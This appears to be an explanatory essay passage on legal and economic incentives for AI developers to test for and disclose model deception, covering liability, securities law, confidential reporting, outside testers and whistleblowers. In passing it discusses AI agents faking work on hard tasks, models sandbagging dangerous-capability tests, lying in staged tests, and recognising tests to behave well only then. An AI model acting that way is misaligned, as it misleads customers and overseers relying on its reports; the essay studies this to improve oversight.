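Derivative suits don't require a misleading statement. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), which arose after contaminated Blue Bell ice cream killed three people, the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors on the allegation that the board had no system for monitoring food safety, the company's most important risk. Anthropic is a Delaware company, and its directors could face a similar claim if they had no system for learning of dangerous findings. These claims rarely succeed when a board has tried in good faith to oversee the company, so directors who receive regular safety reports are fairly safe from liability. Because the claim concerns oversight of the models, it also wouldn't penalize directors for failing to tell the public about them.

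As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. But Delaware law lets only shareholders, not the people affected, sue to enforce that balance. In a listed company, those shareholders must hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

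### What private developers escape

OpenAI had not listed its shares by early December 2026. A private developer can raise billions of dollars from wealthy individuals and institutions without filing a registration statement, publishing risk factors or reporting every quarter. Section 11 does not apply to such sales.

Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act applies to private companies too, because it covers private sales of securities. The SEC charged the blood-testing company Theranos with fraud in 2018, after it had raised more than $700 million from private investors by exaggerating what its technology could do. A private AI developer that shows investors a safety rating it knows to be unreliable risks a similar charge.

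Large investors can also demand information before they invest. They may see test results that no customer has seen, but they usually sign confidentiality agreements first. If the developer in case B shows its 4% figure to a venture fund, it may have met its obligations to that investor without telling its customers about the figure.

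## How disclosure duties change what developers look for

Almost all the duties described so far depend on what a developer knows or should have known, so a developer can avoid many of them by not looking. US law on lead paint creates the same incentive. Anyone selling a home built before 1978 must tell the buyer about any lead paint they know of, but they don't have to test for it. An owner who tests and finds lead must tell every later buyer, so they may prefer not to test and truthfully report knowing of none.

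AI developers make a similar choice when they decide whether to look for deception. Outsiders find this choice harder to criticize because nobody can list all the ways a model might misbehave, so a developer can omit a test without leaving an obvious gap.

### The price of finding a fault

Suppose a developer can spend $2 million to test its model for a particular fault. All figures in this example are invented. There is a 20% chance that the model has the fault, and the test never misses it. If the test finds the fault, the developer must disclose it, which costs $40 million in lost sales, and repair it, which costs $5 million. An unrepaired fault causes $100 million of harm to other people.

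Testing therefore costs the developer an average of 2 + 0.2 × (40 + 5) = 11. If the developer isn't liable for faults it didn't know about, not testing costs it nothing, so a developer that cares only about money doesn't test. If it has to pay for all the harm, not testing costs it an average of 0.2 × 100 = 20, so it tests.

Now suppose the developer can report the fault to a regulator in confidence, which reduces the cost of disclosure from 40 to 5. Testing then costs 2 + 0.2 × (5 + 5), or 4. The developer still does better by not testing, because confidentiality removes most of the penalty for testing without giving the developer a reason to test.

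The test is good value for society. Many customers who leave the developer will buy from its rivals, so part of the 40 in lost sales is only a transfer between companies. If rivals gain 30 of it, society loses 10, and testing costs society 2 + 0.2 × (10 + 5), or 5, to prevent an average of 20 in harm. This assumes that the rivals' models don't have the same fault. If the rivals never tested their models, customers may be switching to ones that are no safer.

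Whether the developer tests depends heavily on the share of the harm it expects to pay for. If that share is s, not testing costs it 20 × s. With public disclosure, it tests only if s is above 55%. With confidential reporting, the threshold is 20%. In case B, s is probably close to zero, because most customers lose only time and money, which injury law usually doesn't cover.

The example also leaves out the profit from a clean result. The test has an 80% chance of finding nothing, and the developer can then advertise that. If this brings in more than 13.75 in extra profit, testing pays for itself without any liability, since 0.8 × 13.75 is 11. Buyers will pay extra for a clean result only if they are suspicious of developers that don't publish one.

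### What buyers make of silence

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed how buyers' suspicion of silence could make companies disclose nearly everything voluntarily, a process economists call unraveling. Suppose four developers know that their agents fake 1%, 2%, 4% and 8% of hard tasks. If all four stay silent, buyers assume each has the average rate, 3.75%, so the developers with rates of 1% and 2% gain by publishing. Buyers then know that the two silent developers average 6%, so the developer with a rate of 4% publishes too. Only the worst developer is still silent, and buyers can work out its rate.

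Voluntary disclosure works only if publishing costs little, buyers can trust the published figures, and they know that every developer has tested. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) drop the last condition in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. Suppose there are eight developers, two at each of four rates of faking hard tasks, and only one of each pair has tested. If the tested developer with the 8% rate stays silent while the other three publish, buyers can't tell it apart from the four untested developers, whose rates average 3.75%. They assume that each silent developer fakes (4 × 3.75 + 8) / 5, or 4.6%, of its hard tasks, so the tested developer looks much better than if it had published its 8% rate.

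Polinsky and Shavell use this to compare a legal duty to disclose with a rule that lets companies stay silent. Let π(h) be a company's profit when buyers believe that its product causes expected harm h. Let h̄ be the average harm across all products, and let n be the harm that buyers expect from a company that stays silent when silence is legal. In slightly simplified notation, what a company gains from learning its own h is:

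With a duty to disclose: E[π(h)] − π(h̄)

Without a duty: E[max(π(h), π(n))] − π(n)

Companies gain more from testing when they have no duty to disclose the results, for two reasons. A company that gets bad results can stay silent and earn π(n), its profit when buyers assume a risk of n, instead of π(h), its profit when they know the actual risk h. A company that hasn't tested also earns less, because buyers suspect it of hiding something and assume a risk n above the average, h̄. More companies therefore test when the law lets them keep bad results to themselves.

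Polinsky and Shavell prove that either a duty to disclose or a right to stay silent can be better for society, but they found no simple way to tell which rule is better. A duty to disclose gives buyers all the bad news that companies have, but companies then run fewer tests, so buyers get less good news. Polinsky and Shavell also assume that the government can discover whether a company has a result. That is uncertain with AI developers, since the evidence may be in millions of unread transcripts.

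The companies in the analysis can't repair their products, but an AI developer can retrain a model or restrict what it does. Extra testing is worth more if it leads to repairs. But a developer that is allowed to stay silent and isn't liable for the harm has little reason to spend 5 on a repair.

Under strict liability, where a company pays for harm however careful it was, the two rules have the same effect. Buyers know they will be compensated, so the risk doesn't affect what they buy. If buyers can protect themselves and lose compensation when they don't take reasonable care, the company wants to share bad news. If the developer in case B had to pay for every fake that programmers missed, it would want them to check its agent's work.

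Real buyers may be less suspicious than the theory assumes. Jin, Luca and Martin tested this on 324 people in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (2015). In each of 45 rounds, one player saw a number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or stay silent, but could not lie. The other player then guessed the number. The first player earned more when the guess was higher, and the second earned more when it was more accurate. In theory, only a player with a 1 should stay silent.

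Players revealed a 4 or 5 about 95% of the time, but most players with a 2 hid it and benefited, because guessers overestimated the numbers of silent players. Behavior eventually matched the theory when players switched roles and learned the true number after every round. General statistics about how often people disclosed each number did not have the same effect. AI customers are more like the players without feedback, because they may catch some faked work but rarely find out what a silent developer saw in its tests.

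### Liability and insurance

The example suggests that making a developer pay for unknown faults gives it a reason to test. Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, studied this incentive more generally. According to the summary in Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, Shavell found that strict liability leads people to investigate and take care to the right degree. Negligence does so only under some versions of the rule, which differ in whether courts count a failure to investigate as carelessness.

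Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that insurance can reverse the result, even if investigating is free. A company that doesn't know whether its product is dangerous can buy insurance at a price based on the average risk. If it investigates and learns that the product is dangerous, it will face higher costs. Investigating is therefore a gamble that a cautious company may prefer not to take.

Whether insurance discourages testing depends largely on what the insurer can verify. If the insurer charged the developer in the example 20 whether or not the developer tested, testing would only add 11 to the developer's costs. An insurer that could verify both the test and the repair could afford a discount of up to 20, which would make testing worthwhile again.

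### Ramakrishnan's argument about evidence

Ramakrishnan argues that injury law discourages AI developers from investigating their own models. Test records can help a victim prove that a model caused the harm, and can show that the developer knew of the danger, which exposes the developer to punitive damages. He accepts that market pressure already creates much of the incentive not to investigate, because bad findings damage a company's reputation, but he thinks lawsuits strengthen it.

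He considers the problem especially serious for AI. Regulators can demand tests from the makers of chemicals and many other dangerous products, while AI developers mostly choose their own tests. Society also relies on these developers to find the risks, because they employ most of the experts and control the strongest models. SB 53 has changed this only slightly, since it doesn't require any particular test.

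A record of testing can also protect a developer. In its answer to the Raine family's lawsuit, OpenAI said that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly and that the model had passed. In the suits over dangerous model behavior that Ramakrishnan examined, every developer that had answered said it had taken reasonable precautions, and none argued that the behavior was impossible to predict or prevent. A developer that had done no testing would struggle to use this defense. But the defense works best when the model has passed its tests, so developers have a reason to run tests they expect it to pass.

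Victims can also argue that failing to test was careless. The law professor Gabriel Weil objects that they would have to prove that more testing would have prevented their injury, which is hard when nobody knows what the missing test would have found. Ramakrishnan answers, correctly, that courts often accept weaker proof of causation when the carelessness is clear. But a developer deciding whether to test can't count on a court doing so years later.

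Strict liability would make the developer's knowledge less important. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) lists it as a possible solution, at least for certain risks. Ramakrishnan is more skeptical in his 2026 article. He points out that evidence of knowledge could still increase punitive damages and awards for pain and suffering. A developer that must pay for any harm it causes also has more reason to avoid creating proof that it did.

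His example is a developer deciding whether to let people download its model. If the model runs only on the developer's own computers and a criminal uses it to attack someone, the developer's logs may show that it was involved. If the criminal has downloaded the model, the victims may never find out which model was used. Under negligence law, the developer could be liable for choosing the riskier kind of release without good reason. Strict liability would not discourage that choice in this way. The argument is persuasive for attacks by strangers, but much less so for case B, where customers know which agent did the work.

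### What companies in other fields have done

Direct proof that a company chose ignorance is rare because companies seldom record why they didn't look, but there is some from the tobacco industry. In the early 1980s the psychologist Victor DeNoble, working for Philip Morris, found that rats would press a lever to get nicotine, which suggested that nicotine was addictive. The company closed his laboratory in 1984. Ten years later DeNoble told Congress that executives had worried about how such research would affect lawsuits.

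People who fall ill have to prove that a particular chemical was responsible, and Wagner (1997) argued in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* that a manufacturer leaves them without evidence if it does no long-term safety research. In later work, Wagner called the result an "ignorance equilibrium". In 1998 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) looked for basic toxicity data on nearly 3,000 chemicals that companies made or imported in large quantities. It found a full set for only 7% of them and none for 43%. These figures fit Wagner's argument but don't prove it, because companies may have wanted to save the cost of testing.

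The most relevant evidence for AI concerns computer security. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed more than 60 people who deal with data breaches, including lawyers, insurers and investigators. They found that lawyers often restricted what investigators wrote down, so that customers suing over the breach could not obtain it. Some investigators produced no written report at all, and some lawyers told them not to recommend improvements. The companies still investigated, but their own security staff learned less from the investigations. Interviews can't show how often this happens, but these suggest that a developer worried about lawsuits might keep testing and stop writing down what it finds.

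Environmental law offers something closer to an experiment. In the early 1990s the brewer Coors spent about $1.5 million studying its own air pollution, found that it was much worse than anyone had thought, and told the state of Colorado. Colorado fined the company $1.05 million and later reduced the fine. Businesses complained that the law was punishing honesty, and more than 20 states passed laws to protect companies that audit themselves. Some of these laws kept audit documents out of court (privilege), and others reduced or waived penalties (immunity).

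Researchers disagree about whether state environmental audit laws worked. *National Conference of State Legislatures Study Finds That State Environmental Audit Laws* (Stoner and Miller, 1999) discusses a survey of facilities which found that the laws had no effect on whether companies audited themselves or disclosed violations. Stoner and Miller both worked for the EPA, which had opposed the audit privilege, but the survey came from an organization of state legislatures.

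Guerrero and Innes, in *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing*, reached a more favorable conclusion by comparing industries across states from 1989 to 2003. They found that legal privilege for self-audits and limited immunity for violations tended to reduce toxic pollution, which they attribute to more self-auditing. Sweeping immunity increased pollution because companies had less reason to prevent it. States didn't adopt these laws at random, so other differences between them may explain part of the result. The study still suggests that protections meant to encourage self-auditing can also shield companies that pollute.

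Disclosure may also harm companies less than they fear. In the early 2000s the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when the hospital was at fault. Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that after the change, the monthly rate of new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 per 100,000 patient visits, and the rate of lawsuits from 2.13 to 0.75. The study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan. The hospitals also told only the affected patients, whereas an AI developer that publishes a failure rate tells all its customers and competitors.

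### Evidence about AI developers

There appears to be no study of whether disclosure duties make AI developers test less. The closest evidence concerns Meta's research on virtual reality rather than its AI models. In September 2025, former researchers told a US Senate subcommittee that Meta's lawyers had restricted research on children's safety in virtual reality after internal studies of its social networks leaked in 2021. Meta denied suppressing research and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in virtual reality since the start of 2022. If the researchers are right, the leak led Meta to limit research that could produce more damaging findings.

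In 2026, however, Anthropic kept searching its records for break-ins after it had disclosed three, although no law required it to. An outside investigator was involved by then, and another undisclosed incident would have been very embarrassing if someone else had found it. This suggests that publicity and outside attention can give developers a reason to look for problems even when liability does not.

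Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, argue that developers design their internal evaluations to confirm that a model is ready for launch, not to find as many failures as possible. They infer this mainly from commercial incentives and past incidents, so the claim is plausible but not directly measured. They also report that only 9% of AI medical tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration have a plan for monitoring problems after release. Medical devices are more heavily regulated than chatbots, which suggests that regulation doesn't ensure that companies keep looking for problems after release.

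The temptation not to look varies between the four cases. In case B, customers will eventually notice some of the faked work, and in case D, the damaged company may detect the attack itself, as Hugging Face did. Not looking therefore protects the developer only for a while in these two cases. In case A, nobody outside the developer is likely to notice that it never ran the staged test. Case C is the most worrying, because the developer wants a low score on a test of dangerous skills and checking for sandbagging can only undermine that result.

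Developers have other reasons to test. A deceptive model is a worse product, many researchers at these companies joined to work on safety, and a developer that uses its own models to write most of its code could be the first to be harmed by a hidden fault. Ramakrishnan accepts that self-interest doesn't explain everything these companies do, but he thinks it would be unwise to assume they are much more altruistic than other manufacturers.

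### Changing the incentive

The table shows the example under several possible reforms. The law requires the developer to disclose any fault it finds, and makes the developer liable for unknown faults only where noted.

| Reform | Cost of testing | Cost of not testing | Does anyone find the fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 0 | No |
| A fine of 50 for not testing, with a one in four chance of being caught | 11 | 12.5 | Yes |
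| Liability for all harm from unknown faults | 11 | 20 | Yes |
| A publicly funded outsider runs the test | 11 | 9 | Yes |
| Confidential reporting | 4 | 0 | No |
| Confidential reporting, and liability for a quarter of the harm | 4 | 5 | Yes |
| An extra penalty of 10 for known faults, waived for prompt disclosure | 11 instead of 13 | 0 | No |

Reforms that only make disclosure less burdensome don't persuade this developer to test, because it still loses nothing by not testing. They become useful when combined with a penalty for not knowing. With confidentiality, for example, much less liability is needed to persuade the developer to test.

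#### A duty to test

A legal duty to test is the most direct solution, but the penalty has to be large enough. A fine of 1, the most SB 53 allows per violation, would be too small in the example even if the state caught every developer that failed to test.

The duty also has to specify a good test. Suppose a weak test costs 0.5 and catches the fault only one time in ten. The developer then has a 2% chance of finding anything, and its expected cost of testing is 0.5 + 0.02 × 45, or 1.4. A developer that can choose between the two tests will choose the weak one. Polinsky and Shavell describe a similar gap in bicycle rules, which require manufacturers to test the brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds but not for a heavier one. AI regulators would have even more trouble writing a good list of tests, since models change every few months and may recognize the tests. A regulator could instead require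 developers to search for deception by reasonable means and to explain what they left out.

#### Liability without knowledge

Full liability for unknown faults works in the example only because victims always win. If they won over only one fault in four, not testing would cost the developer 5 on average, and it would again prefer not to test. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages when a developer injures someone without having taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm. Tripling the damages for developers that hadn't tested would raise the average cost of not testing to 15, enough to make testing the better choice. *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner 2022) likewise argues for liability rules that make companies investigate what they have deliberately avoided learning.

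No multiplier helps if the developer can't pay. A company with assets of 50 can lose at most 50, so not testing costs it no more than 10, and it doesn't test. The largest AI developers could pay for most accidents but not for a catastrophe. Ramakrishnan therefore also suggests making directors personally liable in some of these cases. He doubts any change to liability would be enough, and concludes that the law must require developers to investigate and give independent parties the power to check that they do.

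#### Outside testers

An outside tester loses no sales when it finds a fault. Williams and Scurrell compare AI with aviation, where regulators certify new aircraft, and with financial auditing, where outsiders check a company's accounts. But aviation testing is not fully independent, because the US regulator delegates much of the work to manufacturers' own employees. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to a fault in new flight-control software for the 737 MAX, and called the outcome catastrophic. A congressional investigation found that Boeing had not told the regulator about this result. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after that software activated wrongly, and 346 people died.

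Outside testers also depend on the developer for access, and a group that publishes an embarrassing result may not be invited back. Ramakrishnan adds that many testers who used to work for the leading developers probably still own shares in them. A legal right of access would end the dependence on developers for access, but it wouldn't remove this financial conflict of interest.

Independent researchers can test a public model without an invitation, but the developer may suspend their accounts for breaking its terms of use. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) asked developers to promise not to suspend or sue people who do such research in good faith. The public loses very little from this kind of safe harbor, because it protects the person looking for the fault, not the company responsible for it. It wouldn't help in case D, where no outsider can reach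 the model.

#### Confidential reporting

Aviation shows what confidential reporting can achieve. In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington, DC, killing 92 people, after its crew misunderstood their instructions. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody had told the other airlines. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of such mistakes, removed the names, and shared the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for people who report an unintentional violation within 10 days, but not for accidents or crimes.

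Legal protection for people who report incidents can greatly increase reporting. After Denmark passed such a law for aviation in 2001, its air traffic service received 980 reports in the first year, compared with about 15 the year before. Most of the increase probably came from controllers reporting incidents they would previously have kept to themselves, since flying is very unlikely to have become that much more dangerous in a year.

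But pilots and controllers usually know about their mistakes without paying for a test. Pilots also risk their own lives, and the law requires airliners to carry recorders. Ignorance is therefore much less attractive in aviation than for an AI developer. Confidential reports to state officials, which SB 53 already provides for, are unlikely to bring in many more findings unless something else makes developers look for them.

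#### Credit and safe harbors

A regulator that doesn't keep findings confidential can instead reward companies for disclosing them. Stretesky's *Corporate self-policing and the environment* describes how the EPA waives or reduces penalties for companies that discover, disclose and correct their own violations. Such a reward makes little difference in the example, because the developer mainly loses sales, which a regulator can't restore. It should matter more in case D, where the model has no buyers and the developer's main worry is a lawsuit or a fine.

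A broader safe harbor would protect developers from lawsuits if they met certain standards. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?* suggests this as a compromise developers could accept, with standards set by a regulator or an industry body. It also proposes a different system, in which customers and developers divide the risk by contract. That system would need minimum disclosures about each model's reliability and a strong group of outside evaluators, since customers can't bargain sensibly over risks they don't know about.

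Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that even a conditional shield gives developers less reason to do more than the standard requires, and could freeze safety practices while people still know little about AI safety. In the example, if running the weak test earned a developer full protection, it would have no reason to run the better one. It would be safer to let a developer use its testing as evidence of reasonable care, as van der Merwe and colleagues also suggest, without guaranteeing that it wins.

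#### Whistleblowers

Protecting whistleblowers makes it harder to hide a finding. If a developer tests, repairs any fault and illegally tells nobody, its cost is 2 + 0.2 × 5, or 3. If employees expose half of the hidden faults, the developer loses the sales in those cases anyway, and the cost rises to 7 plus any penalty. This makes both concealment and testing less attractive. A developer that distrusts its staff may decide not to test, so that they have no findings to expose.

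Whistleblower laws should therefore also protect employees who report that their company refused to look. A rejected request for a test is often easier to prove than a hidden result, because emails may record both the request and the refusal. Private agreements can discourage employees from reporting. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after journalists reported it.

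Financial rewards can make employees much more likely to expose wrongdoing. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examines 216 alleged frauds at large US companies. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care but only 14% elsewhere. Health care companies often bill the government, and federal law gives people who expose fraud against the government a share of the money it recovers. An AI law could give whistleblowers a similar share of fines, though SB 53's fines are probably too small to motivate a well-paid engineer.

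### When disclosure does harm

If developers find more problems, they will have more to disclose, and customers can follow only so many warnings. On the figures used earlier, a programmer who checked every hard task because of a 0.8% rate of faked work would lose 23 hours a year compared with one who ignored the warning. People who see too many warnings stop reading them. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the drug safety alerts on their computers. Many of those alerts were unimportant, so ignoring them was often reasonable, but the habit makes it easier to miss a serious one.

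Findings from tests designed to provoke bad behavior would make this problem worse. Suppose a developer publishes warnings about 20 behaviors found in such tests, each with a 5% chance of ever appearing in ordinary use. On average, 19 of the warnings will concern behavior that customers never encounter. The developer could publish all 20 results for researchers but warn customers only about behavior that it has also seen in ordinary use or that would be disastrous even once.

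Publishing the tests themselves carries a different risk. Developers train new models on text from the internet, which includes papers about how earlier models misbehaved. In 2025 Anthropic reported that an early version of Claude Opus 4 had learned from published transcripts of one of the company's deception studies, and sometimes responded as if it were in the study's invented scenario. A model trained on a published test may also recognize it later and behave well only during the test. Researchers often mark their files with a unique string of characters so that developers can exclude those files from training. This fails if someone copies the text without the string or a developer doesn't filter for it.

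A developer can avoid most of this harm without hiding the result. In case A, it could publish the number of runs, the number of lies and a general description of the situation, and give the exact scenarios only to a regulator or an outside tester. This would make the test harder for outsiders to repeat, so someone independent has to be able to check that the summary is fair. Customers would lose little, because a programmer deciding whether to trust an agent needs to know how often it lies and in what circumstances, but doesn't need the exact scenarios.
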